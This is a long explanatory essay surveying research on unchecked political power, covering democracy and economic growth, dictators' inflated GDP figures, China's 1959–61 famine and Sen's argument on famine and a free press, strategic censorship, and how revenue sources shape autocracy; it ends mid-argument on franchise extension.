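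Later work on the same data disagrees about the size of the effect. *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2019) corrected a statistical bias in the original methods and found a substantially larger long-run effect. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (Pesaran and Smith, 2026) found a much smaller one. The original model assumes that, shocks aside, all countries' incomes follow parallel paths. Allowing different trends reduced the estimated long-run gain from 21% to between 4% and 6%, with standard errors of 3 to 3.6 points, so the effect is no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

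In the simplest version of their estimates, the initial boost from democracy rises from 0.77% to 0.95%, but gains also fade faster, at about 16% a year instead of under 4%. The long-run gain is therefore about 5.8% (0.947 ÷ 0.164). The dispute is mostly about whether the benefits of democracy accumulate for decades or level off within a few years.

Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, even found that democracy slowed economic growth from 2001 to 2019. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy, roughly the gap between Mexico and Denmark, reduced growth by about 2 percentage points a year. Because growth can also affect democracy, they used only differences in democracy that they could trace to five older causes, such as death rates among European colonists centuries ago, which recent growth can't have changed. But the diseases that killed the colonists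 may still hold back growth today, and Narita and Sudo accept that none of the five is ideal. Their estimate also implies that the political difference between China and the United States slows US growth by 6 percentage points a year, which is hard to believe.

Recent studies still disagree about whether democracy helps economic growth, according to Knutsen's *Business case for democracy* (2026). Democracy probably helps somewhat, but the 20% figure is too uncertain to be strong evidence against concentrated power.

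### Whether dictators' growth figures are true

All these estimates rely on GDP figures that governments report, and dictators have the motive and the means to exaggerate them. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, checked the reported figures against night-time light recorded by satellites. Light tends to increase as an economy grows, and a government can't easily fake it.

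Martinez compared reported economic growth with changes in night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary gives the example of a true 2% being reported as 2.7%.

The test assumes that nothing else about autocracies makes their GDP rise faster for the same increase in light. A shift towards services or the spread of electricity to villages might have that effect without any lying. Martinez found that such differences, including urbanisation and the quality of statistical offices, didn't explain the gap. In an earlier draft, Martinez (2017) also found a larger gap when governments had the most to gain from exaggerating, such as in years of low growth and before elections, which is hard to explain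 by village electrification.

The satellite data are a weaker point. *Lost in Translation?*, a review of how economists use night-time light, criticises their reliance on the older, less accurate series that Martinez used. Errors in that series would matter most if they differed between democracies and autocracies.

If Martinez is right, studies that take official figures at face value probably understate the benefits of democracy. But exaggerated growth figures would not account for the effect Narita and Sudo found. An autocracy that reported 4% growth would really have grown by about 3%, and a one-point difference is too small to explain their result.

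### What happens when a ruler dies

Averages across regimes don't show whether individual leaders matter. Comparing growth under different leaders doesn't either, because growth affects who stays in power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less likely when growth is good, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They excluded assassinations, whose timing might, and compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

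Economic growth sometimes changed sharply after a leader died. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year during the part of Mao's rule that the data cover, and by 5.9% a year afterwards. In Mozambique, growth went from −7.7% a year under Samora Machel to 2.4% after his death in 1986. But growth fluctuates anyway, so Jones and Olken tested whether it changed more than usual when a leader died.

It did. The variance of the changes, a measure of how widely they spread, was 31% higher than normal. Yearly growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 points, and each average covered five years, so the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average comes to:

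√(0.312 × 6² ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth a year

The figure was 2.1 points in autocracies. No effect was detectable in democracies, but with only 22 deaths the test could have missed a modest one. Among autocracies, the effect was strongest where no party or legislature constrained the leader.

These results support the view that unchecked rulers have more influence, but they don't show that such rulers do more harm. On average, growth barely changed after a ruler's death, because improvements in some cases offset declines in others. Growth did not recover more after the deaths of longer-serving leaders, although we might expect it to if power steadily corrupts. A dictator's regime usually survives his death, so the comparison is mostly between one autocrat and the next. Jones and Olken also found no unusual change in wars, but wars are rare enough that their sample might not reveal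 one.

It is also very hard to tell which leaders were good for growth. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the contributions of 650 leaders and could distinguish only about 45 from zero. Autocrats weren't overrepresented among the 45, because growth in autocracies is so erratic that a leader's effect is hard to separate from luck. Seretse Khama, the elected first president of Botswana, had the largest positive contribution. Average growth during a leader's tenure was almost useless as a measure of the leader's effect, so a boom is poor evidence that a dictator ruled well.

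### Lee Kuan Yew or Mobutu

Defenders of strong rulers usually cite Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew and South Korea before its move to democracy in 1987. Both countries' growth was real. Cutting a reported growth rate of 10% by as much as Martinez's estimate implies would still leave 7.4%, which is extremely fast.

Both countries had a capable civil service, which most autocracies lack. In *Democracy, State Capacity, and Economic Growth*, Knutsen (2013) found that democracy helped growth where the state was weak but not where it was strong. On that evidence, Singapore may have given up little growth by restricting political competition, while Zaire gave up a lot. But officials who follow rules also limit what a ruler can do on a whim, so Singapore is a doubtful example of unchecked power. A good growth record also doesn't rule out other harms. In 1980, South Korean soldiers killed well over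 a hundred people in Gwangju while crushing protests against military rule.

The type of autocracy also matters. *Democracy versus dictatorship?* reports that party-based autocracies outperformed democracies during spells of accelerating growth, while democracies were better at preventing large collapses. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, found that single-party regimes grew faster than personalist regimes or monarchies. But autocracies with stronger legislatures did not grow faster, so not every check seems to help.

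Knutsen's main finding is that economic growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, based on data from more than 180 countries going back to 1789. He cites Francis Fukuyama's remark that autocracies might do well if Lee Kuan Yew could run them all, but they get a Mobutu or a Marcos just as often. On this view, unchecked rule mainly widens the range of outcomes.

A wide range of results needn't be bad if people can remove rulers who do badly. Suppose half of all rulers make the economy grow by 5% a year and half make it shrink by 1%. In one country, the first ruler stays for 25 years whatever happens. In another, people replace a bad ruler after five years and keep a good one. Both countries start with an income of 100.

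| After 25 years | Nobody can remove the ruler | People replace bad rulers every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 25 years of decline | 50% | 3% |
| Average income | 208 | 270 |
| Income in the worst case | 78 | 78 |

The two countries have equally good rulers and the same worst case, but the second reaches it only if it draws a bad ruler five times in a row, a 1 in 32 chance. People who live in one dictatorship can't average out good and bad rulers the way an investor with money in many of them could.

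The example is too favourable to elections because it assumes that voters recognise a bad ruler, which Easterly and Pennings's results make doubtful for ordinary differences in growth. But even if voters knew nothing and replaced every ruler after five years, the chance of 25 years of decline would still be only 3%, although equally long runs of good government would be just as rare. The example also overstates how secure most dictators are, since most lose power well before 25 years, but it fits Mobutu and would fit lock-in.

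The argument from range is a weaker defence of unchecked rule when the outcome is mass killing. In an average across countries, growth under a ruler like Lee Kuan Yew can make up for the growth lost under a bad one. No ruler can offset the Khmer Rouge's killings in this way, because the best a government can do is kill nobody. Most governments, including most dictatorships, already come close to that, so a wider range of outcomes can only mean more deaths.

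## What unchecked rulers fail to learn: famine and the press

Before and during China's famine of 1959 to 1961, the government took too much grain from villages because it relied on old and sometimes false figures, and its leaders mostly refused to believe the warnings they got. These failures could cause a famine without any plan to kill people. The famine is the main example in another argument against unchecked rule, that rulers harm people through ignorance as well as cruelty. The usual proposed remedy is a free press, so the famine is also an early test of the claim that access to information limits concentrated power.

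### Why people tell a feared ruler what he wants to hear

A ruler can't inspect every field, so he depends on reports from people whose careers, and sometimes lives, he controls. Suppose a village leader risks dismissal if he admits to a poor harvest and can expect promotion if he reports a record one, so he adds a little to the true figure. The county official who totals the villages' figures has the same incentive, and so do the officials above him in the prefecture and the province. If each of the four adds 10%, the figure that reaches the capital is 46% too high (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46).

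The ruler then sets taxes or quotas based on that figure. When the policy starts to fail, any official who says so has to contradict his own earlier report and imply that his superiors made a mistake. Most will keep quiet, so the policy continues. The ruler may also have chosen his officials for loyalty. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators, almost as a rule, end up in an "informational vacuum" among loyal but incompetent subordinates.

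Ordinary people also hide their real opinions in public for fear of the consequences, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. This helps explain why revolutions surprise people. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2012), a chapter by the economist Ronald Wintrobe, uses the Roman emperor Nero as its example of a ruler who can command admiration but can't find out whether it is genuine. Nero was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did, and he entered musical contests while emperor.

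The dilemma in Wintrobe's title is that the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so repression leaves him less sure how much support he has. Wintrobe concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, tested that conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, crowds always cheer a popular ruler, and they sometimes cheer an unpopular one out of fear. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that the ruler is popular. In a mild regime, crowds might cheer an unpopular ruler 10% of the time, and in a harsh regime 90% of the time. After hearing cheers, the ruler can work out the chance that he really is popular:

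Mild regime: 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 81%

Harsh regime: 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 32%

In the harsh regime, the ruler learns almost nothing from the cheering. He can send out the security forces, which costs money and may be unnecessary, or trust the crowd and risk losing power. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu trusted the crowd in December 1989, when he addressed a rally in Bucharest, apparently expecting support. People jeered, and he was dead within four days.

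But Wintrobe's conclusion doesn't always follow. In the model, the most repressive rulers send out the security forces even when crowds cheer, and they stay in power. This adds little expense because the forces are already on the payroll. The rulers taken by surprise are moderately repressive ones who were unlikely to be popular to begin with. Rulers can also learn something, and discourage challengers, by holding elections that they partly control.

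Ignorance therefore doesn't reliably bring a dictator down, since soldiers can protect him even from enemies he doesn't know about. It can still be disastrous for his subjects, because he can't use soldiers to find out how much grain there is.

### China's Great Famine

By the late 1950s, China's government controlled the production, distribution and consumption of food. Villagers farmed collectively, ate in communal kitchens and could not legally store their own grain or move somewhere with more food. After the autumn harvest, the state took a share of the grain, mainly for the cities, and each village lived on the rest. Between 16.5 million and 45 million people died in just over three years, most of them in the countryside.

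China produced enough food in 1959 to prevent mass death, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). The paper uses data for 19 provinces, where about 87% of the deaths occurred. Food production per head fell by about 15% in 1959 but still came to 2,421 calories a day, about three times the paper's minimum for survival of 804. Even after the state had taken its share, villagers had an average of 2,329 calories a day.

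804 calories seems very low for people to live on for months. But the argument doesn't depend on that figure, because the average was also above the 1,871 calories that Meng and colleagues estimate for heavy labour and healthy growth in children. Villages also had to keep some grain as seed, which would reduce the margin but probably not eliminate it. For the average village to have fallen below the survival line, the state would have had to take 73% of the 1959 harvest, but it reported taking 24%.

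If there was enough food on average, some places must have had far too little. Meng and colleagues found that death rates during the famine were higher in provinces that produced more food per head, the reverse of what we might expect if poor soil or bad weather had caused the shortages. In normal years there was no such relationship.

Officials exaggerated harvests, so the pattern could have come from false figures. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated each province's production from data that were harder to fake, such as rainfall, temperature, land area and how well the land suited grain. They also used the 1990 census to count survivors in 511 counties who were born around the time of the famine. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer of these survivors.

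Their proposed explanation is the way the state set its quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota in advance, based on the harvest they expected, and aimed to take nearly everything above what villagers needed. In a simplified example with invented numbers, two farming regions have equal populations, and each needs 100 tonnes of grain to avoid starvation. The government plans to leave each with 150 tonnes and send the rest to a city. Then the harvest is 20% smaller than expected in both regions.

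| Tonnes of grain | Richer region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 200 |
| Quota, fixed in advance | 150 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 240 | 160 |
| Left after the quota | 90 | 110 |

The richer region starves and the poorer one doesn't, even though together they have exactly the 200 tonnes they need. A 20% loss is 60 tonnes in the richer region and 40 in the poorer one, and since the quotas don't change, villagers bear the whole loss. If the government had known the true harvests in time, it could have taken 140 tonnes from the richer region and 60 from the poorer. The city would still have received its 200 tonnes, and nobody would have starved.

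False reports make this worse. If the richer region's officials had exaggerated the expected harvest by 10%, to 330 tonnes, the quota would have been 180 tonnes, leaving the region only 60.

The government often took more than a year to verify a harvest, so it based quotas on production from two or more years earlier. Decades of war had wrecked the transport network, few villages had a telephone, and remote ones could take weeks to reach, so part of the delay had nothing to do with fear. But politics made the delay worse. A purge in 1957 sent many capable officials for "re-education", which left fewer statisticians to estimate the 1959 harvest. The small committee that made nearly all the decisions about grain had met twice a week, but Mao cut its meetings to six a year.

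The rigid quotas were partly a response to dishonesty. Villages had a reason to under-report their harvests to keep more grain, and ambitious local leaders had a reason to over-report. Both had less to gain from lying when the quota didn't depend on that year's report, but an honest report of a bad harvest didn't reduce the quota either.

China's leaders did receive some accurate information. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised the possibility of famine at a leadership meeting in July 1959, before that year's harvest came in. Mao dismissed him, and that autumn the government took a larger share of the grain. Other leaders argued that if production was falling, the cause must be weak enforcement of collective farming. Meng and colleagues think that acting on Peng's warning could have reduced deaths.

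The worst months were in early 1960, and the government didn't respond systematically until that summer. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, drawing heavily on its reserves and importing more than it exported.

### Other explanations for the famine

The government blamed the weather. Bad weather could explain part of the fall in production, but not so many deaths when there was enough food per person on average.

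Many historians and economists put more weight on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise China within a few years. It moved workers and land from farming to projects such as steelmaking, and some researchers think communal kitchens wasted a lot of food before it ran out. Others point to the government's decision to prioritise feeding cities, or to its commitments to export grain. James Kung and Shuo Chen emphasise officials' career incentives. According to the summary of their work in *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018), provincial leaders who had more to gain from promotion were more likely to falsify figures on the grain they collected, and more people died as a result. Kung and Chen attribute about 16% of the deaths to political radicalism.

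Most of these explanations are compatible with rigid quotas, which account for roughly 32% to 43% of the deaths by Meng and colleagues' estimate. Meng and colleagues also tested whether political zeal could explain why productive regions suffered more. It apparently can't, because the more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous. The test is limited, since it covers fewer than 20 provinces and uses crude measures of zeal, such as how many people ate in communal kitchens.

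None of these percentages estimates how many people died because others were afraid to speak, since a democracy with China's roads and telephones would also have counted the 1959 harvest late. But it's hard to believe that it would have taken until the summer of 1960 to act when millions of people were starving.

### Sen's claim about democracy and famine

The economist Amartya Sen generalized that argument in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), writing that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press.

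In his account, famines are easy to prevent if a government tries. The victims are mostly poor people who have lost their income, so a public employment programme that pays wages lets them buy food. The difficulty is getting the government to act in time. Newspapers help by reporting hunger early, and a government that ignores the reports faces criticism from opposition parties and may lose the next election. Leaders who don't face opposition parties or elections can let a famine continue without suffering much themselves, since they don't go hungry.

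Sen mainly compares India and China. India had famines under British rule until 1943, four years before independence. Famines stopped once the country had a multiparty democracy and a free press, although it remained very poor and had serious droughts, as in 1973. China did better economically in many ways but had the largest famine on record, and its government kept the policies responsible in place for three years because no opposition party or newspaper could attack them. Sen also cites Botswana and Zimbabwe, which got through severe droughts in the early 1980s without famine, so wealth can't be the whole explanation.

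Mao himself made a similar point about information after the famine, telling officials that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below". By "democracy" he meant discussion within the Communist system, not elections or independent newspapers.

The comparison has two weaknesses. More than 60% of famine deaths in the twentieth century occurred in economies without markets, such as China, the Soviet Union and North Korea. These countries combined dictatorship with state control of food, and it is difficult to separate the two. A dictator who leaves the grain trade alone can't make the mistake shown in the table. (Sen's list of famines under undemocratic rule also includes Ireland and India under the British, so state control of food can't explain all of them.)

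The other weakness is that China hasn't had a famine since 1961, even though it still has no free press or competitive elections. Its government took almost 30% of the grain at the peak in 1960, but cut that share to about 10% by 1965. So a dictatorship can learn from a catastrophe, though in this case it did so only after tens of millions of people had died.

Critics have also looked for famines in democracies. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) argues that one occurred in the Indian state of Bihar, where the authorities declared a famine in April 1967 after a severe drought. One survey found that daily food consumption in several areas had dropped from 2,200 calories per person to nearly 1,200. The official death rate was 13.9 per thousand in 1967, compared with a normal rate of about 10.

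Whether Bihar refutes Sen depends on what counts as a "substantial" famine, which he doesn't define precisely. If the statistics are right, about four extra people in every thousand died there that year. In China, even the lowest estimate implies about 25 in every thousand over three years, averaged across the whole country. Bihar is good evidence against the claim that democracies never have famines, but much weaker evidence against the view that democracy keeps famines from becoming enormous.

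Sudan is a more serious problem for Sen. It had competitive elections and a free press in the late 1980s, yet an exceptionally severe famine struck the south between 1986 and 1989. Southerners had too few seats in the national assembly, and the press largely ignored them. The south was also at war with the government, which makes famine more likely under any political system. Still, the case suggests that newspapers and elections protect a group of people only if journalists report on that group and politicians need its votes.

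Press freedom can also help without democracy. Myhrvold-Hanssen gives the example of Nigeria in 1973 and 1974, when relatively free newspapers under a military government drew attention to drought in the north and brought help from other Nigerians.

The most important limit is that newspapers give less attention to chronic hunger than to sudden disasters, because a hunger rate that barely changes from year to year isn't news. When Myhrvold-Hanssen was writing, more than half a century after independence, 53% of Indian children under five were malnourished. Sen accepts this limit. In 1989 he and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher death rate than China's in ordinary years caused more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. Democracy and a free press may have saved India from a disaster like China's, but they did not make India safer than China for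 the poor.

### Newspapers and disaster relief in India

*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) compared 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992, which avoided many of the problems of comparing whole countries. All the states had elections and a fairly free press, but newspaper readership varied widely. State governments were responsible for much of the relief, so voters knew whom to blame.

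Their theory starts with politicians who don't care about the poor but want to be re-elected. Helping drought victims wins votes only if voters find out about it, so the theory predicts that such politicians will do more where more people read newspapers.

Besley and Burgess measured how much subsidised food each Indian state distributed when its harvest fell, and how much it spent on relief when floods damaged crops. They controlled for permanent differences between states and for changes that affected all of India in a given year. They then tested whether states with higher newspaper circulation responded more strongly to a bad harvest or a flood.

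States with higher newspaper circulation increased food distribution more when food production fell. After a 10% drop in production, a state with median circulation distributed 1% more food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28% more. The second increase is more than twice the first, but it is still small compared with the lost harvest. Spending on flood relief followed the same pattern.

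Income and education probably don't explain the better response, although newspaper readers tend to be richer and better educated. Average income had no detectable effect on relief. The effect of newspapers came entirely from those in regional languages such as Malayalam and Tamil, not from those in English or Hindi. If education were the cause, English-language papers should have shown an effect too. Regional papers are more likely to cover a local drought, and the people at risk are more likely to be able to read them.

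As a further check, Besley and Burgess estimated the effect of newspapers again, using only the differences in circulation that they could trace to who owned the papers. Papers owned by political parties, for example, tended to attract fewer readers. The estimated effect was larger than before. This check is less convincing, because a state where parties own many newspapers may also differ in how its politicians treat the poor.

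The study measured relief, not deaths, so it doesn't show how many lives newspapers saved. It also can't show what newspapers would do without elections, because every state held elections, and they seem to have mattered too. States responded more strongly to disasters if turnout had been high at the previous election, and they distributed about 15% more food in election years and the years just before them. The evidence from India is therefore about newspapers combined with elections, and it may not apply to a dictatorship, where people might learn just as much from a newspaper but can't vote the ruler out.

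### Dictators who allow some reporting

A dictator might still want newspapers because he can learn from them which of his officials are corrupt or incompetent, but he risks the public learning it too.

Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin modelled this choice. In their model, a dictator can't see how well his officials work. A free press would help him monitor and discipline them, but it would also show citizens how badly the country is run, and they might revolt. A dictator with a lot of oil stays rich even if his officials do their jobs badly, and he would lose a great deal in a revolution. He therefore suppresses the press and relies on secret police to watch his officials. A dictator without oil needs a productive economy, so he is more willing to risk a free press.

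That model treats press freedom as all or nothing. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, examines a compromise in which the government lets journalists investigate local officials but limits how many bad stories they can publish. Suppose the limit is 20 stories a month. If there are 12 scandals, all of them appear, but if there are 80, only 20 do, and readers can tell only that there were at least 20. Corrupt officials still run a one-in-four risk of exposure when there are 80. But people with a grievance can't tell whether they are part of a small minority or a large one, so they are less likely to think a revolt would succeed.

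For this to work, journalists have to stay away from national politics. China's practice in the 1990s and 2000s fits this pattern fairly well. Lorentzen recounts that in 1994 the main state broadcaster began *Focus*, a prime-time programme that included investigations of official corruption. At the end of 2007, China also held 29 of the 127 journalists imprisoned worldwide.

*Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao 2018), a survey experiment with about 60 Chinese media professionals, similarly found that censors tended to tolerate complaints about poor public services and to block challenges to the Communist Party's leading role. They were far more likely to block a story that contained both.

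The compromise seriously limits what a ruler can learn. In Lorentzen's model, a government that stops publication at 20 stories doesn't find out about the other 60 either, so it gets an accurate count of its problems only when there are few. A press limited this way would have been little help in early 1960, when the government needed to know how many villages were starving.

The model predicts that the government will allow newspapers less freedom when discontent is high, and possibly also when information it can't control, such as internet posts, becomes more common. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) reports that journalists once had some freedom to cover the economy, but that the authorities have since restricted economic journalism and even arrested people for reporting bad economic news.

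Even when people complain openly, their complaints may not reach anyone who can act on them. Pan and Chen studied leaked emails from a prefecture propaganda department in south-central China that monitored online posts. The department's reports from 2012 to 2014 covered 3,423 complaints. Pan and Chen compared the reports it sent to the provincial government with those it kept within the prefecture.

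The department was more likely to pass complaints about schools or pollution up to the province than complaints that accused the prefecture's own government of embezzlement, graft or violence. It also protected county officials who had ties to the prefecture's leaders, but not those without. It could do this by leaving information out, so it rarely had to lie.

This is one prefecture, and officials elsewhere may be more honest. Most of the complaints stayed on public websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. Provincial leaders could have read them there instead of relying on summaries from the officials they were supposed to be checking, and AI might now make that easier. By the end of 2016, none of the prefecture's leaders, including those whom citizens had accused of corruption, had been implicated in the national anti-corruption campaign.

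## Why rulers have needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers

Indian politicians sent more relief where more people read newspapers because they needed those people's votes. A ruler who never faces an election still needs money, labour and soldiers. If ordinary people supply these, they can refuse, which gives the ruler a reason to bargain with them.

Suppose a king needs 100 bags of silver a year to pay his army and officials. If all the silver comes from taxes and half the taxpayers refuse to pay, he is 50 bags short and may be unable to pay the soldiers he would send to collect the rest. If a silver mine supplies 80 bags and taxes only 20, the same refusal leaves him 10 short, so he can still pay almost everyone while he waits for the taxpayers to give in.

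### Bargaining over taxes

Charles I of England governed without Parliament from 1629 to 1640. He raised money from customs duties, fines and ship money, a levy for the navy that he extended from coastal counties to the whole country. This was enough while he stayed out of expensive wars. When the Scots rebelled, he couldn't afford an army to fight them, so he had to summon Parliament. Its members wanted him to deal with their grievances before they voted him any money.

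The political scientist Margaret Levi set out a general theory of such bargains in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). She assumes that rulers want as much revenue as they can get. *Why haven't you read Blanton & Fargher (2008)?* (2014), a post on an archaeology blog, summarizes her theory as saying that their revenue depends on each side's bargaining power, the cost of making and enforcing agreements, and how long the ruler expects to stay in power. A ruler who expects to lose power next year has little reason to avoid ruining farms that could be taxed in ten years.

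Collecting taxes by force alone is expensive because it takes many inspectors and guards. Levi describes an alternative called quasi-voluntary compliance. Most people pay willingly if they believe that the ruler will keep his side of the bargain and that their neighbours are paying too, and the ruler punishes those who don't pay. In her account, English kings conceded more to Parliament than French kings did to their subjects because the English kings were weaker, but Parliament's consent eventually let them raise more tax. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) extends the idea to enlistment, since people are more willing to serve a government they regard as legitimate.

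The people who pay taxes have the leverage, and they may be a small part of the population. Medieval English kings bargained with nobles, clergy and landowners, not with peasants. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay that applies Levi's theory to democratic Athens, argues that the poor majority ruled there but the bargaining power of the rich limited taxation.

### What thirty premodern states gave their taxpayers

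The anthropologists Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher tested Levi's theory on 30 premodern states in *Collective Action in the Formation of Pre-Modern States* (2008). They scored each state on the public goods it provided, such as roads and famine relief, on its bureaucracy, and on how far people could control the ruler. The totals ranged from 23.5 for Bakitara, a kingdom in what is now Uganda, to 52 for classical Athens.

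*Collective action, premodern good government*, a review by Blanton and Fargher-Navarro (2024), reports that states that drew money and labour from nearly all households provided more public goods. The recipients didn't necessarily gain any power, and a ruler who needs taxpayers may prefer to give them grain rather than a say in government. Ming China ranked near the top of the scale of collective government even though it had an emperor. Its government surveyed land to make taxes fairer, provided famine relief and opened official posts to commoners, but commoners could not vote the emperor out. The Mughal Empire, also among the more collective states, had no procedure for removing its ruler.

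The bargain also had drawbacks for taxpayers. The more collective states counted and recorded their people and collected much higher taxes than the most despotic rulers in the sample, who generally provided little and left people alone.

States with larger populations provided considerably more public goods (a correlation of 0.69), so some of these goods may be what any large state needs to function, rather than a response to taxpayers. Blanton and Fargher-Navarro also acknowledge that their method doesn't trace the order of events, so it can't show whether broad taxation came before good government.

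### Measuring autocracy from palaces and plazas

*The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, March 2026) extends the comparison to societies that left little or no writing. It covers 31 polities, or independent political units, in Europe, Asia and the Americas, some at more than one date, for a total of 40 observations.

The researchers combined any written records with evidence from buildings, art and city layouts to infer who made decisions in places such as Mohenjo-daro, a city that flourished in the Indus Valley more than four thousand years ago. Palaces and monuments to rulers suggest that one person or family held power, while council halls and open plazas suggest that more people took part. The Field Museum's *New study shows democracy has deep global roots* (2026) adds pyramids with a tiny space at the top and roads that all run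 towards the ruler's residence as signs of autocracy.

The autocracy index runs from 0 to 6, with higher scores meaning more autocratic. It combines 27 questions in six groups. Four groups cover how concentrated power was, and two cover how far ordinary people could take part. Most answers score 0 or 1. The researchers averaged the answers within each group and added the six averages.

One group of questions, for example, concerns where people made decisions. Suppose a capital had a walled central precinct (1) and a palace (1) more than five times the size of an average house (1). The palace's exact size, 50 times the average, adds 0.5. Officials met in an administrative building, which scores 0.5 because it was less exclusive than a palace but less open than a council hall. Nobody knows whether the villages had meeting places, so that question isn't counted. The group's average is 4 ÷ 5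 = 0.8.

Some of the questions are debatable. For example, a rectangular meeting room counts as more autocratic than a round one, so the British House of Commons, which is rectangular, would be rated as more autocratic on that question.

Feinman and colleagues then compared the index with other features of each society. One was external revenue, which is income that rulers can control without the population's cooperation. Their measure covers royal estates, slavery or other forced labour, mines and similar resources, and long-distance trade routes. Societies with more of these sources tended to be more autocratic (R² = 0.54). The index was much more weakly related to population (R² = 0.11).

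R² measures how well a straight line through the data fits. Someone who guessed the average autocracy score for every society would make errors. Squaring those errors and adding them up gives a total, and R² is the share of that total that disappears when the guesses come from the line instead. The typical error shrinks by less than R² suggests, because R² uses squares:

External revenue: 1 − √(1 − 0.537) ≈ 32%

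Population: 1 − √(1 − 0.112) ≈ 6%

Knowing where rulers got their money therefore makes guesses about how a society was governed roughly a third more accurate, whereas knowing how many people they ruled barely helps. This is strong evidence against the old view that large societies must have powerful rulers. Monte Albán, a city in southern Mexico, had relatively collective government for more than a thousand years.

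### Problems with the 2026 study

The sample reflects the researchers' expertise rather than random selection, and seven of the 40 observations are Rome at different dates. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the link with external revenue, because a correlation this strong would be very rare even among 31 unrelated cases.

A bigger worry is that the same specialists scored both how a society was governed and how its rulers raised money. An archaeologist who thinks of a king as a despot may be more likely to conclude that he controlled the trade routes. The team also began from a theory that linked governance to revenue, and revised some questions after trying them out. Two members of the team reviewed the scores for consistency, and the data are public, so sceptics can rescore the cases.

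Some of the measures also overlap with autocracy itself. Feinman and colleagues call finance the strongest indicator of autocracy, but their measure of spectacular ritual has a higher R², at 0.585. That measure includes whether the ruler was the central figure in the ritual and whether he claimed to be a god, so a strong correlation with autocracy is expected. Slavery causes a similar problem, because a society that enslaves many people has already excluded them from its decisions. Slavery also fits poorly under "external" revenue, because a ruler with slave estates depends heavily on the people who work there. They can't safely refuse to work, so they gain little leverage from his dependence.

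The finance scores record which sources of revenue existed, not how much each one brought in. But the theory is about each source's share of revenue, and a king who gets 5% of his income from a mine is in a very different position from one who gets 80%. Every society in the sample raised some revenue from its own population, and the results for internal revenue alone were weaker.

Finally, the cause could run in either direction. External revenue may free rulers from depending on their subjects, but rulers who are already powerful can seize mines and go to war for plunder. *Vicious Cycles* (Feinman 2026) describes a feedback loop in which concentrated power and unequal access to resources strengthen each other. The comparisons don't adjust for other differences between societies, so they can't show how much each direction contributes.

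A state's sources of revenue don't alone determine how widely it shares power. Athens had silver mines worked by slaves and, for much of the fifth century BC, tribute from its allies, yet it was one of the most democratic states in the ancient world. It also needed thousands of rowers for its navy. An Athenian opponent of democracy, now known as the Old Oligarch, conceded that the poor deserved their influence because they manned the ships that made the city powerful.

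### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

Oil offers a modern test because it can pay for a government that taxes its people very little. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross suggested that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces. It may also make a country rich without the changes in education and work that usually help democracy.

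Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. They used data going back to 1800 to test whether individual countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. In general, the countries did not, and some estimates linked greater reliance to more democracy. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958, when it was already one of the world's largest oil exporters.

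Jørgen Andersen and Ross's *The Big Oil Change* (2014) reanalysed those data and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy from the 1970s onwards. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit in many countries. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, just as prices rose steeply.

This timing fits the bargaining theory, because oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money. But Andersen and Ross proposed the break after seeing that the longer record didn't support the original claim, and a few decades of data can't rule out other causes. Oil probably helps some autocrats stay in power, but it doesn't usually turn democracies into autocracies.

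### The vote as a concession

People who pay little tax can still threaten to revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that this threat led nineteenth-century elites to give the vote to people who would use it to tax them.

An elite that feared revolution could have paid the poor to stay quiet. But the poor can seriously threaten revolution only at certain times, such as during a slump, and the elite can stop paying once the danger has passed.

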